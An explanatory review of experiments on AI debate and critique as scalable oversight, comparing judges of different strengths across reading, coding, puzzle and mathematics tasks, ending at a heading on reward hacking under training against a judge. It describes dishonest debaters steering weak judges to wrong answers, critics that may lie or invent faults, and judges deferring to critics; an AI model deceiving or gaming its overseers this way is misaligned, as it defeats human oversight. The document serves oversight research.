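Most of the experiments with persuasive debaters hid a story from the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* calls this kind of information gap a poor proxy for a capability gap. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with both kinds of gap, using judges of different strengths.

### Nine tasks and four judges

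The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, each with one right and one wrong answer. In three reading tasks, only the debaters could see the source text. The texts were QuALITY stories, short Wikipedia articles with yes-or-no questions, and, for the very hard science questions in GPQA, an expert's explanation of the right answer.

In five "closed" tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw:

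- MMLU has school and college exam questions on many subjects.
- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.
- GPQA appears again, this time without the expert's explanation.
- GSM8KQA has school mathematics problems, with two short programs as the possible answers. One problem asks how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, and the judge has to pick the program that gives 5.
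- PrOntoQA has logic puzzles. The right answer is a valid chain of reasoning, and the wrong answer is the same chain with its statements negated.

The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could access. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model in the study that could process images, so it judged its own debates on this task.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater throughout the main experiments. It argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words a turn, and submitted the most persuasive of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best judge, Gemma 7B was the worst, and the other two were about equally good. All four are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge. The differences between the judges are more likely to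 be of lasting interest.

Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols. In two, the judge answered alone, with or without the article. In the other four, the judge heard a consultancy or a debate, each in an assigned or an open version.

### When the judge sees everything

On the closed tasks, debate made judges more accurate than assigned consultancy did. Whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge:

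| Judge | Skill gap to the debaters | More accurate on closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Large | Direct answering |
| GPT-3.5 | Medium | Debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Medium | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | None | Direct answering |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5's results are of little use for studying oversight because it was judging copies of itself. They therefore give most weight to the two judges of intermediate ability and conclude that debate has a small advantage or none. Setting Gemini Pro 1.5 aside seems fair, but it is harder to justify doing the same with Gemma 7B, because debate is meant for judges far behind the models they judge.

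If judges could recognise and ignore unhelpful debates, reading a debate would never make them less accurate. The losses therefore mean that some debates led judges to wrong answers on questions they would have answered correctly alone.

To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use this. The other 12 transcripts, from TruthfulQA, showed more varied failures. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer.

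Only three of the 24 failures came from poor arguing by the honest side. In Khan and colleagues' reading experiment, by contrast, most failed debates failed because of poorly chosen quotations. Better debaters can choose better quotations, but they can't do much for a judge who doesn't recognise a correct objection as correct. The sample is small, though, and this judge was as capable as the debaters.

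Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't help either, and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges focused on their own reasoning and paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

### When the judge lacks the article

Debate had a clearer advantage on the reading tasks. Three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than after an assigned consultancy or when answering without the article. Gemma 7B was again the exception, and was no more accurate after a debate than when answering without the article.

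But all four judges did best when they had the article. Even a weak model did better by reading the text itself than by judging a debate in which two stronger models argued over extracts. Debate therefore recovered only part of what the judges lost without the article, so a developer who can give the judge the source should probably do that first.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This explanation fits both sets of tasks. A judge who hasn't seen the story is close to guessing at first, so a quotation can help a lot. On a closed task, the judge usually has some idea of the answer, so a persuasive argument can make the judge's answer worse as well as better.

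Two earlier experiments with human judges show that presenting arguments for both sides is not enough. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The workers could look at the story, but few people could read it in that time. Some also saw quotations that human writers had chosen for each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well.

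| What the workers saw | Accuracy, depending on the type of question |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped but the arguments did not, possibly because the two sides never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added counter-arguments. This time the 16 judges had all done well in a pilot and had five minutes for each judgement. Under the standard bonus scheme, they chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with quotations alone, 72.8 per cent after reading the opening arguments and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

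These judges had little time, but they had access to the story, and the quotations directed them to the relevant passages. Debate looked much better in later studies that withheld the text from judges.

### Does debate work best at medium gaps?

On closed tasks, debate might help only within a middle range of gaps, while direct answering might do better when the gap is smaller or larger. Carro and colleagues offer this as a tentative reading of the 2024 results and their own.

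A simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose a judge working alone is right a share *a* of the time. It can follow a share *f* of debates, and gets all of those right. In the rest, the two sides' arguments cancel out and the judge guesses, even on questions it could have answered alone. Its accuracy after a debate is then

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2,

so debate helps only if f is greater than 2a − 1. Here are some invented judges:

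| Judge | Accuracy alone (a) | Debates it can follow (f) | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 58% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 68% | 45% | 72.5% |
| Strong | 90% | 75% | 87.5% |

The weak judge does worse with debate because it can follow so few debates. The strong judge can follow most of them, but it was already right more often without debate, so it had more correct answers to lose. With other numbers, debate could help every judge or none, so the model makes it plausible that there is a middle range of skill where debate helps, but doesn't show that one exists.

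Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and did not hide any text. These are the results for people and for models without an instilled belief:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
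| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Only the changes for people, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B's result fits the idea that debate harms very weak judges. It started with a fair amount of relevant knowledge but ended up doing no better than chance. Two other small open models also lost accuracy, though not significantly.

The other results in the table fit the idea of a middle range less well. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy because it was too close to the debater in ability. But GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy and improved, so closeness on this task can't be the whole explanation. People were presumably the furthest behind the debater, yet they gained the most. If the middle range exists, its limits must depend on the kind of judge as well as the size of the gap.

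*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* provides some further evidence for the lower end. It used three sets of expert-level questions on which two models disagreed. Judges of a standard debate were right 49.2 per cent of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed between the two answers. The paper's theory also assumes that a judge with no ability at the task picks a side at random, as the simple model above predicts when f is zero.

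The pattern in the 2024 study has other possible explanations:

- GPT-3.5, the only judge that clearly gained, was also the only one that Google had not made. The debaters were Google's too, so the difference could have come from the model family.
- Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate on the reading tasks either, even though those debates contained evidence it needed. It may have been bad at reading long transcripts, whatever the size of the gap. When the researchers added six worked examples to its instructions, it stopped giving usable verdicts on three of the tasks.
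- The judges had probably seen few debates in training. Kenton and colleagues think that a limited amount of practice at judging might be enough to put debate ahead of direct answering.

The loss for the strongest judges is the most credible part of the pattern. Khan and colleagues had already seen a similar result when GPT-4 judged its own debates, and Elasky and colleagues later found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The loss for the weakest judges is plausible, but it may be due more to poor reading than to poor reasoning. The evidence for a gain among mid-level judges is limited to one judge and one p-value.

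### How large a crossover could go unnoticed?

The five closed tasks had 640 questions between them. If a judge is right about 70 per cent of the time under both protocols, and the two sets of verdicts are independent samples, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 640) ≈ 0.050,

or about 5 percentage points. For a single task with 128 questions it is about 11 points, which is too wide to say much about individual tasks.

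Kenton and colleagues did better than this, because they gave the judge the same questions under each protocol and used a paired test. Questions that are easy or hard under both protocols then drop out of the comparison. What matters is how often exactly one of the two protocols leads to the right verdict:

| Questions that only one protocol gets right | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 42% (as with independent samples) | 5.0 points |
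| 30% | 4.2 points |
| 20% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 2.5 points |

Suppose direct answering has a true lead of 3 points with one judge, and debate has a true lead of 3 points with another. A developer might care about this crossover, but with a 5-point margin of error, neither lead would usually be significant. Testing the 6-point swing directly wouldn't solve the problem, because subtracting one uncertain difference from another raises the margin to about 7 points. With a single judge, even a true lead of 5 points would have only about a 50 per cent chance of being significant, and an 80 per cent chance would require a lead of about 7 points. Testing both protocols on the same questions might reduce the required lead to 5 points, if their results differed on one question in five.

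By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a gain of roughly 5.3 points with independent samples, and Gemini Pro 1.0's p-value of 0.1 to a difference of about 4.2. With the paired figures for one question in five, they would be about 3.7 and 2.9 points. If both differences favoured debate, it probably helped the two judges by similar amounts, although only GPT-3.5's result was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

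Noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because direct answering was significantly better at one end and debate was significantly better in the middle. GPT-3.5's gain, taken by itself, could be noise, because with four judges and independent tests, the chance of at least one comparison looking significant by luck is about 19 per cent.

### When the arguing model chooses its answer

Open consultancy resembles direct feedback more closely than direct answering does. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while the weaker judges did worse in debate. So debate did worse relative to open consultancy as the skill gap widened, the opposite of what debate's supporters predict.

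The reason is the trade-off mentioned earlier: in debate, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong choices, but also a few more of its right ones. Let q be the share of questions on which the model chooses correctly. If debate costs the judge *l* points of accuracy on those questions and gains it *g* points on the others, it raises overall accuracy only if

(1 − q) × g > q × l.

Gemini Pro 1.5's choices in this study give the following figures:

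| Task | Model's choice is right (q) | Points debate must gain on wrong choices for each point lost on right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 88% | 7.3 |
| Closed | 84% | 5.3 |
| With pictures | 71% | 2.4 |

The better the model, the harder it is for debate to win on accuracy, even if it remains just as good at exposing errors.

For training, as explained earlier, the judge's accuracy matters less than how much more often it approves right answers than wrong ones. Debate increases that difference whenever *g* is larger than *l*. On the closed tasks, for example, a protocol that gained 4 points on wrong choices for each point lost on right ones would lower the judge's accuracy but still give a better training signal. Kenton and colleagues also think it matters most that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether to accept a finished model's answer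 might reasonably prefer consultancy.

Some of the losses of right answers may be avoidable. The opponent in these debates always had to defend the other answer, even when the first model had chosen correctly. The researchers suggest letting both models choose freely, so that they can agree.

### Did stronger debaters help?

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters, in a tournament between Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which picked the best of four drafts. Each debater made only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged. They calculated Elo ratings for persuasiveness from the results, as Khan and colleagues had done.

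On the reading tasks, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer. But on the reading tasks this advantage grew only slightly with the debater's rating, and on the closed tasks it showed no clear trend. The researchers consider the overall effect on accuracy marginal and weakly encouraging for debate.

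They suggest that debaters mattered less on closed tasks because the judge depended on them less for information. Another likely reason is that this judge was at least as capable as every debater, so it could often work out the answer without them. A second run with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge gave somewhat similar results, but only the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 were clearly stronger than that judge. The tournament is therefore a poor test of debate when the debaters are more skilled than the judge.

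The ratings may also reflect the judges' bias, not just skill. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models favour arguments from their own family.

Two other results were mildly discouraging. Picking the best of four drafts seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate, and three rounds of debate were no better than one. Debate's supporters would have hoped for an improvement from both, because picking the best draft approximates training with less compute, and later rounds give debaters a chance to expose each other's mistakes.

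But none of these models had been trained to debate, so training had never rewarded them for using a second or third round well. They may also have been poor liars, like Khan and colleagues' debaters. Kenton and colleagues called training the debaters the most immediate next step, and several of these researchers took part in the 2026 training study.

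## When does a weak judge gain from hearing a critic?

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others when the judge can see everything. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check.

### A critic that is free to agree

In this version of debate, a proposer writes a solution. A critic with no assigned side reads it, says whether it is correct, and gives reasons. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic loses if it objects to a correct solution, and both the critic and the proposer lose if the critic approves a wrong one.

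The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. The experiments also included answer-only grading and a short debate that stopped after the critic's opening statement. The programming tasks were 976 contest problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid that is correct in every cell.

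They scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge who approves nearly everything when most answers are right. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *d* the wrong answers it rejects, *b* the wrong answers it accepts and *c* the right answers it rejects. Then

F1 for right answers = 2a / (2a + b + c),

F1 for wrong answers = 2d / (2d + b + c),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Here are two invented judges, each marking 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

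| Judge | Accuracy | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 55 right and 15 wrong answers | 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

In each of the five pairs of models, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The table shows how many problems each could solve alone, and how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained from debate compared with open consultancy:

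| Task | Debater / judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Difference | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

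The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two results don't rule out a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

The difference in solve rates, the most obvious measure of a skill gap, doesn't predict the gain. The first two pairs had almost the same difference, yet one gained 14 points (or 7 with a simpler prompt for the judge) and the other about 1. The third pair had a larger difference and gained nothing. Both puzzle pairs had large differences and large gains, but that could be due to the puzzles.

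Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pair, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent. About 26 per cent of the proposer's answers were wrong, so the judge went from accepting roughly 61 per cent of them to 33 per cent. It rejected right answers about as often as before. The judges in the two puzzle pairs also accepted fewer wrong answers, down from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent of all answers for Opus and from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent for Gemini.

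When Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, it wrongly rejected 21.0 per cent of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0 per cent. Hearing only the proposer's defence cut wrong rejections to 2.5 per cent but raised wrong acceptances to 27.7 per cent, presumably because an explanation makes any answer easier to believe. Adding a critic reduced both kinds of error compared with the defence alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) respond to an objection to macro-F1 in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same project. A researcher from earlier debate experiments had pointed out that the measure favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. When half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50 per cent at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90 per cent at random scores about 0.40. They calculate that this effect explains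 only about 1 point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in all three successful pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 points. The gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers, which matters most for training, grew by 26 to 29 points.

### What separated the pairs

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held for all three successful pairs and for neither of the others. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when grading the answer alone. The judge also checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the next table, the critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong verdicts, and the last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict:

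| Debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

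In the short debate, the checking rates of the two weakest judges fell further, to 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and 25 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

A critic helped the judge on one programming problem. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a three-node test that neither debater had tried, saw the program build a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the program.

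gpt-oss-20B did much worse with a good objection. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic raised exactly that case. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

The gain seems to depend on how the critic compares with the particular judge. Being much better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict a gain, since this was true of all the debaters, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

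Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so it is unclear whether debate would help if only one condition held. The checking rates are also rough, because a model graded the transcripts and no person had verified its grading.

It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked the critic's answers. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, which is the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap probably exists because the questions a good critic gets wrong are harder. But if most of it comes from the judge deferring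 to the critic, a developer could get almost the same result by using the critic as the judge. Showing the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons would help settle this, but none of the four formats did so.

Deferring to the critic is also safe only if the critic is honest. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight researchers need to test models that are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to train models under both kinds of rules.

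### One critique was enough

The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the short debate and the full one led to the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, the short debate cost about 2 cents a problem and the full one about 6. Rebuttals could still help in training, which this experiment did not include.

A second consultant was not a good substitute for a critic. When two consultants each defended their own solution, the judge in the larger Qwen pair did no better than with a single consultant, and the judge in the smaller pair did significantly worse.

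Before these experiments, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. Elasky and colleagues note that these critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up as models improve.

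### Replacing only the judge

The five pairs differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the gap. Elasky and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison. They kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates on programming problems exactly as they were and gave them to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. They also repeated both versions with a simpler prompt for the judge. These are the macro-F1 scores:

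| Judge | Prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 points |

Debate scores were almost the same with either judge, but without a critic, the weaker judge scored noticeably lower than the stronger one. Debate's lead was therefore larger with the weaker judge, and direct feedback was never ahead. This is some of the clearest evidence that direct feedback can be nearly as good as debate when the skill gap is small and worse when it is larger, though it comes from only two judges and one kind of task.

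The size of debate's lead depends heavily on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and required a worked check. These instructions sometimes led the judge to invent faults. In one case, both debaters had approved a correct program, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. The simpler prompt removed these instructions and halved debate's lead with the weaker judge. But the same change made gpt-oss-20B a worse judge under all four formats, partly because its verdicts were more often unreadable. Debate still produced no detectable gain for that pair.

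The lead probably doesn't keep growing as judges get weaker. In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. Judges below that level tend to summarise the arguments rather than check them, and they make basic arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check something. This fits the idea that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is medium-sized.

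### Mathematics, and the choice of baseline

In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues updated their post with results from three sets of difficult mathematics problems. The scores are again macro-F1, based on 721 to 745 problems for each pair:

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Short debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
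| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate improved accuracy significantly over consultancy for the first two pairs. One of these, the gpt-oss pair, had gained nothing on programming problems, so whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the models.

On mathematics, full debate beat answer-only grading by about 5 points for the larger Qwen pair, matched it for gpt-oss and trailed it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair. All three judges did worse when they heard the proposer defend its answer than when they only read the answer. Elasky and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that these defences often persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. Part of debate's apparent success on mathematics therefore comes from comparing it with judges who heard only the proposer's defence,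 which was worse than hearing no argument at all. The gains on programming and puzzles are more solid, because debate beat answer-only grading by 15 to 19 points in the three successful pairs.

The original paper left out mathematics because, in trial debates, the final answer was sometimes right even though the critic had let an unproven step pass. An answer key can't detect that kind of failure, and the later results still depend on an answer key.

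In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, using a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, the judge accepted 90 per cent of wrong answers with debate and 30 per cent with answer-only grading. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks. One task, for example, described a date range as including both end dates, but its test expected one day fewer. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks and flagged 57 per cent as having at least one such problem. Their explanation is plausible, since judges can't be expected to agree with a wrong answer key. But they abandoned several sets of problems for similar reasons, and most real work has no reliable answer key.

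### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on debate to assign rewards:

1. Collect a small sample of answers to the kind of task in question, and establish which are correct.
2. Have the judge grade each answer alone, and have the critic grade the same answers.
3. Use debate only if the critic is clearly better.
4. Read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it tests the critic's claims or just repeats them.

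The sample doesn't have to be large. If the critic is right about 85 per cent of the answers and the judge about 75 per cent, a sample of 200 answers gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points on the difference, and less if the two tend to be right about the same answers.

The difficult part is establishing which answers are correct. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help with research ideas and experimental designs, but experts could need weeks to judge whether those are correct, or may not be able to judge at all. A developer could run the audit on easier tasks of the same kind, but a critic that beats the judge on those may not beat it on harder ones. The results also apply only to the critic and judge tested, so the developer would need to repeat the audit if either changed.

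The critics rarely objected to correct puzzle solutions, doing so in at most 1.7 per cent of all cases, but on programming problems the figure was between 3.0 and 10.7 per cent. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the program may easily believe such a trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as a specific input on which the program fails.

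### People who already have an opinion

All of these judges were models. Michael and colleagues had tested debate with people, but noted that their judges began without a strong opinion and that debate might work differently on people who had one. Carro and colleagues designed their study to test this, so about half of their judges started with a mistaken belief about a little-known scientific or technical topic. A judge might believe, for example, that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

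| Protocol | People's accuracy before | People's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Assigned consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline after consultancy was not. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The study split its 507 participants between five experiments. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group started 10 points lower, and would have risen to about 50 per cent even if the debates had only confused everyone into guessing. Its final score of 57.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Its 9-point lead over the consultancy group has a margin of about 15. The result is encouraging for debate, but less decisive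 than it looks from the p-value.

Some of the other findings make mere confusion a less likely explanation. In two of the experiments combined, people were right 61.3 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74.0 per cent of the time when they were at least 75 per cent confident. People who were guessing wouldn't show that pattern. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement helped people judge a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance.

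*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also studied prior beliefs, dividing its judges into those with mainstream views on COVID-19 and climate change and those with sceptical ones. Debate did better than consultancy there too. According to Carro and colleagues, people improved less in this study than in theirs, but they also started out more accurate. COVID-19 and climate change may be a harder test than obscure technologies because many people have firm opinions on them.

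### Can weak models stand in for people?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, and six became less accurate, though most of the declines were not significant. A researcher who had picked one of the eight to represent human judges would probably have concluded that debate doesn't work. Debate was also no better than consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell by 6.3 points after debates and 7.8 points after consultancies.

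Since most of the models had little room to improve, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the other half. That brought their starting accuracy close to that of the human judges:

| Judge | Change after debate, no instilled belief | Change after debate, instilled belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 points | +1.0 |
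| Gemini 3 Flash | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.5 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.3 | −1.5 |

The only significant changes were for GPT-5.2 in the first column and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in the second. So which models most closely resembled people depended on the instructions. The instructions were awkward because they required the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its answer if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first part. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had more success with a similar method. Its model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas.

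This matters a great deal if people will do the judging, but little if a model will, since the developer can test that model directly. Weak models are still useful for comparing many protocols cheaply, but the best protocols then need a trial with people. It would also help to know whether people check a critic's claims about as often as the model that stands in for them, since Elasky and colleagues measured this only for models.

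### Letting the models reach agreement

Most of these experiments use free-form debate, in which the models can argue however they like. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Elasky and colleagues depart from the traditional version by letting their critic agree with the proposer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* goes further and asks both models to settle their dispute before the judge decides.

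The two models begin with different answers. In each turn, each model reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

The experiment used 620 cases in which one of the two models was right. These are the average accuracies over two pairs of arguing models and two weak judges:

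| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and questions. But a judge could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and always believing the stronger model. Debate did worse than letting each model make its case separately, so the exchange of arguments seems to have made the task harder for these weak judges.

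The judge had almost no influence on the outcome. The models agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge's small influence also helps to explain why the method did better than debate with the weakest judge but worse than debate with two stronger ones. A better judge can make more use of a debate, but it can add little once the models have agreed.

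The method assumes the models are honest, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* states. Even honest models sometimes converged on the wrong answer, and a judge that accepts nearly every consensus won't catch this. Debate was meant for models that may not be trustworthy, so a fair comparison would have to include models that try to deceive the judge.

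## Does the ranking change when models are trained against the judge?

Most experiments so far used finished models that had never trained against their judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which they trained copies of the same model against the same weaker judge, some alone and some with a critic, and compared the results throughout training.

### Two roles for one model

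The tasks were competition mathematics problems, half for training and half for testing. The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. The skill gap stayed fairly small, reaching about 8 percentage points on the test problems.

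In the single-model version, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. A third version, RLVR, rewarded the proposer for matching the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit for the first two. In the other two versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

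If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25, so each side could gain only at the other's expense. The same model played both roles, with different instructions, and roughly half of each batch trained it as proposer and half as critic. As critic, for example, it wrote several critiques of the same solution, and training favoured the ones that won the most votes from the judge.

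Sharing one set of weights between the two roles saves memory, but what the model learns in one may interfere with the other. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as training improves the proposer's first answer, which is all that a developer would keep.

Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

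### A measure that catches both kinds of hacking

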